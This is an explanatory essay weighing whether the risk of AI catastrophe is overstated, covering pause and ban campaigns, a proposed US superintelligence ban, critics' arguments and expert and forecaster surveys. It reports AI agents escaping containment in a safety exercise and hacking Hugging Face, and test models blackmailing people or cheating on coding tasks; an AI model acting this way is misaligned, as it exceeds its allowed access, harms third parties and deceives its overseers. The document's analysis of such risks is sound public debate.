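# Is the risk of an AI catastrophe overstated? The case for and against the critics of "Ban AI" movements

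## Who wants to ban AI, and who says they exaggerate?

"Ban AI" is a loose name for several campaigns to halt or limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The campaigners include protest groups, researchers, politicians and some employees of AI companies. Most believe that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. Their critics, who include a Harvard psychologist and the President of the United States, reply that the danger is exaggerated and that a ban would give up large benefits.

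The dispute is about frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and what may come after them. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and nobody has built one yet. Campaigners fear that such a system would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its makers or users did not intend. They also fear loss of control, meaning that people could then no longer correct or stop it.

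A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins very large numbers of people, whether or not humanity survives. Existential risk is narrower and covers only the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Someone can dismiss existential risk and still worry about catastrophic risk, such as an engineered disease that kills millions.

### What the campaigners ask for

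The mildest demand is a pause, a temporary halt that ends when stated conditions are met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the labs carried on. Two months later the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which wants an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also wants training of the most powerful general systems to go ahead only if developers can guarantee safety. If nobody can give that guarantee, the pause does not end, and in practice it is hard to distinguish from a ban.

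Some heads of AI companies have accepted a pause in principle, provided that others pause too. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected their remarks from early 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

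A stronger demand is to ban superintelligence but not other AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further and wants an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence everywhere. Yudkowsky had complained in 2023 that a six-month pause did not go far enough, since making such systems safe might take decades. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

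Limits on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, have support from a more mixed coalition. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is championing the companion bill in the House. It would stop construction until Congress passes a list of other laws. According to Gizmodo, these would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, but also protect electricity prices, the climate and jobs, and share AI's economic gains with the public. Someone can therefore support the moratorium without believing that AI threatens humanity. The bill's findings also mix safety and economic concerns. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes Musk both on AI as "summoning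 the demon" and on robots taking all the jobs.

None of these campaigns asks for a ban on AI as such. *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Ginnia Cheng's portrait of the activists in Huck, includes Laiba Rehman, who put an astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. Even Rehman sees promise in the technology and wants safeguards. Others in the piece worry about jobs, the unpaid use of artists' work or the electricity data centres use. "Ban AI" is therefore largely the critics' label, but it has some basis. A moratorium on data centres would slow harmless uses of AI as well as dangerous ones, and a broadly drafted ban on superintelligence can cover existing products, as the main American bill shows.

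### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. This made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, as Walker (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The sponsors base their case partly on an incident in July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to their assignment. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or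 delay work if their models outran their safeguards, and the sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

The definition of superintelligence narrowed in the three weeks before the bill reached Congress. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text introduced on 23 September covers only a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to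 count as artificial general intelligence, AI that equals human reasoning. Such a model would plausibly have met the earlier definition, so the change matters for products already on sale. Even the later definition sets the bar below superintelligence in the usual sense, which means far exceeding the best humans at nearly all tasks.

The prohibition would be permanent. The proposal would also pause systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations, a threshold GPT-4 had already crossed in 2023, according to outside estimates. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI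 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere, using export controls as one of its tools.

Individuals who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, or a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

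Much of the criticism concerns the bill's ban on systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which is separate from its ban on superintelligence itself. These traits include the ability to deceive humans and "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning help that lets a person do more harm than existing tools allow. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points to two more, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their own publicity that today's models can do both. The bill would therefore, Schlangen argues, make current frontier models illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, and its criminal penalties would extend to people who broke the law recklessly as well as intentionally.

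Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of future medical breakthroughs. A program that reads X-rays has none of the traits the bill targets, so the bill would not ban AI in general. But the sponsors say that current models have two of those traits. If they are right and a single trait is enough, the bill would ban current models as well as hypothetical future ones.

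The bill has support within the AI industry, and not all of the industry's opponents endorse it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists current AI company employees among the bill's backers. One is Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the present path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and wants an enforceable deal between Washington and Beijing, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". The bill is unlikely to pass. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and lawmakers had failed to agree on much weaker rules. By November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI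 repeatedly designs better AI. Casar's social media slogan for it was "Ban RSI".

### The autumn of 2026

The bill arrived during an unusually public argument set off by a resignation. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry. Coxon wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. Coxon did not accuse the companies of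 faking that work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Two days after the resignation, a reporter asked President Donald Trump about the danger of human extinction from AI. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump had no such concerns. He was worried about losing the race with China, in which he claimed the US led by about a year.

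On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We must pace the frontier", which called for slower development because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and, without guardrails, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks and asked for government help with international coordination. Neither asked for the Sanders-Casar ban, but the leaders of two rival companies had now called for restraint on their own main business.

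Trump responded on 14 September in a series of social media posts. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him calling the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The same day, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump while on stage in Los Angeles, and the two agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Share prices had slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out.

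PauseAI's first demonstration, outside a Microsoft office in Brussels in May 2023, drew a handful of people, but a year later there were protests in thirteen countries. After Coxon's resignation, Rehman and other volunteers organised an emergency protest to demand government action. Coxon's posts reached a larger audience than any march could, and the movement's reach in 2026 owed at least as much to insiders' warnings as to its own protests.

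On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

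### The critics

Trump is the loudest critic, but David Sacks, an investor who advises him on AI, makes a more developed version of the political case. Sacks attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. His accusation is about who spreads the warnings, so it could be true even if the warnings were right.

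The scholarly critics dispute the danger itself. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, has long held that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a will to dominate. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to put inventions to use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who for years led AI research at Meta, thinks that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, cannot reach human-level intelligence. John Mueller, a political scientist known for arguing that Americans inflate threats to their security, including terrorism and nuclear weapons, sees AI as another inflated threat.

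Pinker also exchanged open letters with Scott Alexander between September and November 2026. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress.

These critics all reassure people about AI, but they disagree about the technology itself, so they should not be counted as supporters of a single position. LeCun thinks present AI is too weak to be the threat that campaigners describe, and that engineers can design its successors to stay under control. Pinker's argument allows for capable machines, as long as they lack any drive to seize power and people go on building them with ordinary care. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept very impressive models in the laboratory, since their case depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into actual use. The White House's position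 depends on AI being enormously powerful. On 22 September, eight days after the "hoax" posts, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right that the technology will decide which country comes out on top, LeCun's reassurance that it is weak does not apply.

New evidence therefore affects some critics' positions more than others. When a model solves a problem that human experts could not, it weakens LeCun's position but barely affects Narayanan and Kapoor's. A survey showing that hospitals and factories had reorganised around AI within a year or two would mainly weaken theirs. The Hugging Face attack bears most on Pinker's position, because the agents broke out while pursuing an ordinary assignment, without anyone having to give them a desire for power.

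## What would it mean for the risk to be overstated?

"The risk is overstated" can mean that campaigners think a catastrophe is more likely, more harmful, closer or harder to prevent than it is. It can also mean that their remedy is too drastic. Each of these claims can be true without the others, so a critic who establishes one has not established the rest.

### Five kinds of exaggeration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 11 people who feared AI and 11 sceptics to argue for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, by the end, the median concerned participant saw a 20% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic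 a 0.12% chance. If the sceptics are right, the concerned group's median estimate is more than 160 times too high.

The risk could also be overstated if the harm would be smaller than campaigners claim. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that firing every nuclear warhead in the world would probably leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could revive the species. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though possible. Campaigners who say that AI would kill everyone may therefore be exaggerating, but an event that killed half of humanity would still be the worst in history.

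Some of the dispute is about dates. The institute asked its participants when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, so the groups may still have disagreed about the chance of extinction.

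Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether anyone can prevent the danger. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what the two said on Lex Fridman's podcast. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier inventions. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. He likens it to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more.

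Someone can reject a ban without dismissing the danger. Vermeer opposes the kind of shutdown that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wants, because people care a great deal about AI's likely benefits. But Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could kill everyone, and wants more safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance.

### What a tenfold exaggeration leaves

If campaigners put the chance of extinction at 10% and the true figure is 1%, critics are right that they have overstated the risk tenfold. But with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction still means about 80 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability).

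Governments already treat a 1% chance of a much smaller disaster as worth a worldwide alert. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a collaboration of astronomers, warns of any asteroid more than about 10 metres across with a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. In January 2025, its *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* gave one such asteroid a 1.3% chance. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across and could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away, enough to devastate a city. The United Nations formally notified all its member states, which the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids* describes as the first alert of its kind.

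One of the sceptics in the forecasting experiment made the same point about AI: "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A ban on superintelligence is a much more drastic step than an alert, however. A 1% risk can justify large efforts to make AI safer without justifying every remedy, and weighing a small chance of disaster against large benefits is a separate problem. If the risk were exaggerated far more, and the true figure were 0.001%, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives, far fewer than the number of people who die in road accidents each year.

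The asteroid's estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1% in mid-February, then fell to 0.004% by 23 February after further observations, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). Nobody can observe a future superintelligence this way, and many critics say that warnings about it are therefore untestable.

### Can anyone test the warnings?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this charge on 6 June 2023, in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. The essay, which Andreessen published through the investment firm a16z, makes an argument with five steps:

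1. Living things have motives because evolution prepared them to compete for survival.
2. AI is not alive and did not evolve. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.
3. AI therefore has no goals, and to imagine it deciding to kill humanity is a category error, like worrying about the intentions of a toaster.
4. People who believe in the danger offer no testable hypothesis. They cannot say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would recognise a danger zone.
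5. Their position is therefore unscientific and should not determine the law.

Andreessen also attacks the motives of the people who give the warnings, but their motives have no bearing on whether the five steps hold.

The third step does not follow from the first two. Evolution is one source of goal-directed behaviour, and Andreessen does not show that it is the only one. Chess programs play to win and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though none of them are alive. The second step also assumes that people control AI, which is what the two sides disagree about. If being lifeless is enough to rule out goals, no AI behaviour could count as evidence against Andreessen's argument, so he fails the test in step four.

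Step four is the strongest part of the argument, but it already had a partial answer. Weeks before the essay appeared, the participants in the forecasting experiment were looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. If no such group had found this by 2030, the concerned participants would worry less. Theory generally didn't move the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views.

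*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a more careful case against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They expect a theory about how training shapes AI to make predictions about existing systems, but they do not demand that anyone produce a hostile superintelligence as proof.

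Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods would give a superintelligence alien preferences that nobody could foresee, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream. They cite models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders answer that these failings are rare, and human rather than alien. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-founders say that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. If bad behaviour supports a theory and good behaviour never counts against it, no observation can refute it.

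Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, whereas gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Training should therefore shape an AI's behaviour more predictably than evolution shaped ours. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers will get only one try, because a hostile superintelligence would win. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world. People could find and fix problems then, as they did with cars and planes.

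Their charge is fair against the claim that AI will look harmless until it is strong enough to win. Someone who believes this expects to see the same things today as someone who thinks AI is safe. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can justify concern before then. That is true, and a claim that nobody can test yet may still be right, but it is a poor basis for the near-certainty in the book's title.

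The cookie comparison is less convincing because we have long experience of colleagues, who almost never poison anyone, and nobody trained them to hand over cookies by correcting them millions of times. A chatbot's friendliness is therefore weaker evidence than a colleague's. The critics' own case also has some of the same flexibility. If they class blackmail as a human drive, it is hard to say what misbehaviour they would accept as alien, and a superhuman system with human vices would still be unsafe.

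Barnett and colleagues make one testable forecast, that problems will show up while people can still correct them. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this, since it exposed a failure in systems too weak to take over the world, though OpenAI was slow to notice it.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same charge against p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Neither a catastrophe nor its absence would prove an estimate of 30% wrong, because the estimate allows for both. The essay contrasts this with John Graunt's 1662 estimate of how many children died before the age of six, which he based on London's death records and which anyone could check. The problem is just as serious for low estimates. A forecaster who says 0.1% can attribute a catastrophe to bad luck, and only a catastrophe with no survivors could refute the 0% that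 the essay attributes to Andreessen.

*Not Even Wrong* recommends narrower claims that evidence could disprove, for example that a particular kind of training makes models deceptive. Researchers can put a model in situations where lying would help it and count how often it lies. They can also count crimes committed with the help of AI, or compare what people can do with and without AI.

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the answers are now known. The participants underestimated the speed of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This weakens the case for dismissing AI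 risk because progress will be slow, but it does not vindicate those who expect catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, participants who saw more existential risk were not significantly more or less accurate than those who saw less.

Someone who is sure that people will keep control of AI should also be able to say what experiment or incident would change their mind.

### Why survival is weak evidence

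Another way to test the warnings is to wait. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the critics, but weaker evidence than one might expect.

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 0.1%, and you think each equally likely to be right. Assume also that the danger is the same every year. On the pessimist's forecast, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.9, so the chance of surviving five is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949. On the optimist's, it is the square root of 0.999, or about 0.9995. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the probability that the pessimist is right after five years of survival:

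0.949 / (0.949 + 0.9995) ≈ 0.487

After five years of survival, the pessimist's share has fallen only from 50% to about 48.7%, because both forecasters thought survival very likely. It would take roughly 210 years of survival to bring that share down to 10%. Survival is stronger evidence against bolder forecasts. If the pessimist had said 95%, the same five years would have cut the share from 50% to about 18%. But if the danger grows as AI improves, the early years were fairly safe on either view, so surviving them is even weaker evidence.

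Survival is also odd evidence because nobody can observe their own extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from the historical record will underestimate how often extinction-level disasters happen. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) disputes that this bias exists. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why survival can still be evidence. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have considered the question if he had died.

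Whether survival counts as evidence hardly matters for the two forecasters. If it is ordinary evidence, the odds are 48.7 to 51.3, and if it is no evidence, they stay at 50–50. But people can only live to check the extinction warnings that failed, so a long list of failed warnings proves little. A record of warnings about smaller disasters is more informative, because survivors can also count the ones that came true.

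### What evidence could separate the two sides?

Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk from Fridman's podcast into their premises. Where an optimist and a pessimist contradicted each other, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were over forecasts or what causes what, and only 11% were over values. Podcast guests may not be typical, but if they are, evidence could settle much of the argument.

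The most useful evidence on loss of control is how models' behaviour changes as they become more capable. Barnett and colleagues' faith in trial and error looks more justified if models deceive their testers and resist correction less often, and less justified if they do so more often or hide it better. For biology and cyberattacks, researchers can measure how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm and compare that with the harm criminals actually cause. The speed at which organisations adopt AI and defenders fix the weaknesses it finds affects how much time there is to adapt. Whether a ban is too drastic depends partly on whether governments could enforce it abroad.

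None of this is likely to end the argument soon. In the forecasting experiment, the METR question was one of the most informative the participants found, but they could expect its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics were watching for lethal technologies and AI that seeks power, so a result that changed one group's mind could easily leave the other's unchanged.

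## How likely do experts and forecasters think a catastrophe is?

The typical AI researcher who answers surveys puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or 10%. The typical superforecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%. Well-known individuals have given figures from under 0.01% to 99.9%. These people were often answering different questions, and small changes in a question can change the answer a lot.

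### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Her team ran the latest in 2024 and posted the report in 2026. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the 1,580 respondents were mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

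Those answers cover more than the chance that everyone dies. A future in which people survive but machines permanently make every important decision would also count as disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods says nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments.

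The 2023 survey shows how much the wording matters. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15%) took part, and assigned them at random to one of three versions of the extinction question:

- When the question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5%.
- When it added "within the next 100 years", the median was again 5%.
- When it was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, the median was 10%.

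Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the third answer should not be higher than the first. Different people answered each version, but random assignment should have produced groups with similar views. The likely explanation is that an event seems more probable once someone has described how it could happen.

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The "over half" figure from 2024 is barely above the top of that range, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first version of the question. A minority of very high answers pulled up the mean, so campaigners can accurately quote the mean and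 critics the median.

Most of the people Grace's team contacted never replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated the possible effect in a discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a survey in which 40% gave at least a 10% chance would reflect a true share of only about 20%. Christiano thought so large a bias implausible, because the invitation described the topic as progress in AI and did not mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

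Some sceptics chose not to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined. When AI Impacts invited non-respondents to the 2024 survey to say why they hadn't responded, only 12 did, and two of them mentioned not wanting to help people who want to slow AI or focus on its long-term risks. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive was. If sceptics were less likely to respond, the survey could overstate the share of researchers who are worried, but the bias would have to be enormous for only a handful to be worried.

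A University College London survey seems to show less concern among AI researchers. More than 4,200 of them responded in the summer of 2024, a response rate of 4%. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The survey also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" From the answers, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that researchers are not especially concerned about an existential threat.

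The two surveys are compatible. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here, and may expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its risks. The London survey is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main concern, but it had no question about how likely they think extinction is.

### Why superforecasters give lower numbers

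People who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting how it will affect the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament therefore compared specialists' forecasts with superforecasters'. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median specialist gave 12%, and even the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

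The participants had four months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence for what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This explanation gives a reason to doubt the high forecasts, but the sceptics' forecasts for 2100 are just as hard to check.

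The institute later ran an eight-week experiment to find out why such groups do not converge. Most of the remaining gap came from different long-run expectations, and little of it depended on anything the participants expected to learn by 2030. More debate is therefore unlikely to produce agreement.

Superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' figure because of their record. One result does favour lower estimates: the participants who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source, according to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Predicting other people's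 answers is a useful skill for a forecaster, but it is quite different from knowing what a superintelligence would do.

Since 2025 the institute has also run a panel that puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecasts are evidence against the shortest timetables, but weaker evidence than they appear to be, because forecasters had underestimated AI before.

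The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked the panel whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The question is part of the panel's ninth round, which *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. A death toll is much clearer than "disempowerment", but wording can still cause mistakes, even among careful forecasters. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out that it had confused people's predictions of what the panel would say with their own estimates of what would happen.

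### Individual estimates and their horizons

The estimates that reach the news usually come from individuals and are often reported without their dates and conditions. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives some of these details in the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay sceptical of AI doom. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) does the same for Scott Alexander's estimates. Sceptics rarely give a number, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes one from Yann LeCun in a list whose highest estimate is Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

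| Person | Estimate | Horizon and conditions | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown | September 2026 | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None stated | By October 2026 | Klainerman |
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | None stated | By November 2026 | Pinker |
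| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | September 2026 | Constantin |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Ten years | September 2026 | Constantin |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | None stated | By August 2025 | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

All the figures except LeCun's refer to human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that the estimates in its list are based on different definitions of "doom", some of which include permanent disempowerment.

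The horizon can matter more than the percentage. Hubinger's 10% looks like the answer that many researchers gave in Grace's surveys, but Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and most of them were not. If the danger stayed the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100:

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54

Someone who thinks nearly all of the danger falls in the next decade could give 10% both for that decade and for a longer period. If two people say "10%" without stating a period, we can't tell whether they agree.

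Some estimates also depend on conditions. Williams's 70% assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so it is partly an argument for slowing down. Christiano has spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, which leaves open when or whether AI will reach that level. Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams reported, so his estimate depends on what companies build next. Even one person's estimates can be hard to compare. In 2023 Hinton spoke of a chance between 10% and 50% but didn't say by when, so that range can't be compared with his 2026 remark.

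The public is also worried, though polls seldom ask for a probability. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). "Somewhat likely" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another. The poll shows that the fear is common, but it is weak evidence about whether the fear is justified.

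### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Pinker is among those who doubt such estimates. The page for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode with Pinker, asks where the "precise-sounding estimates" of our odds of extinction come from. Doubters suspect that a figure such as 20% looks like a measurement but only expresses how worried someone feels.

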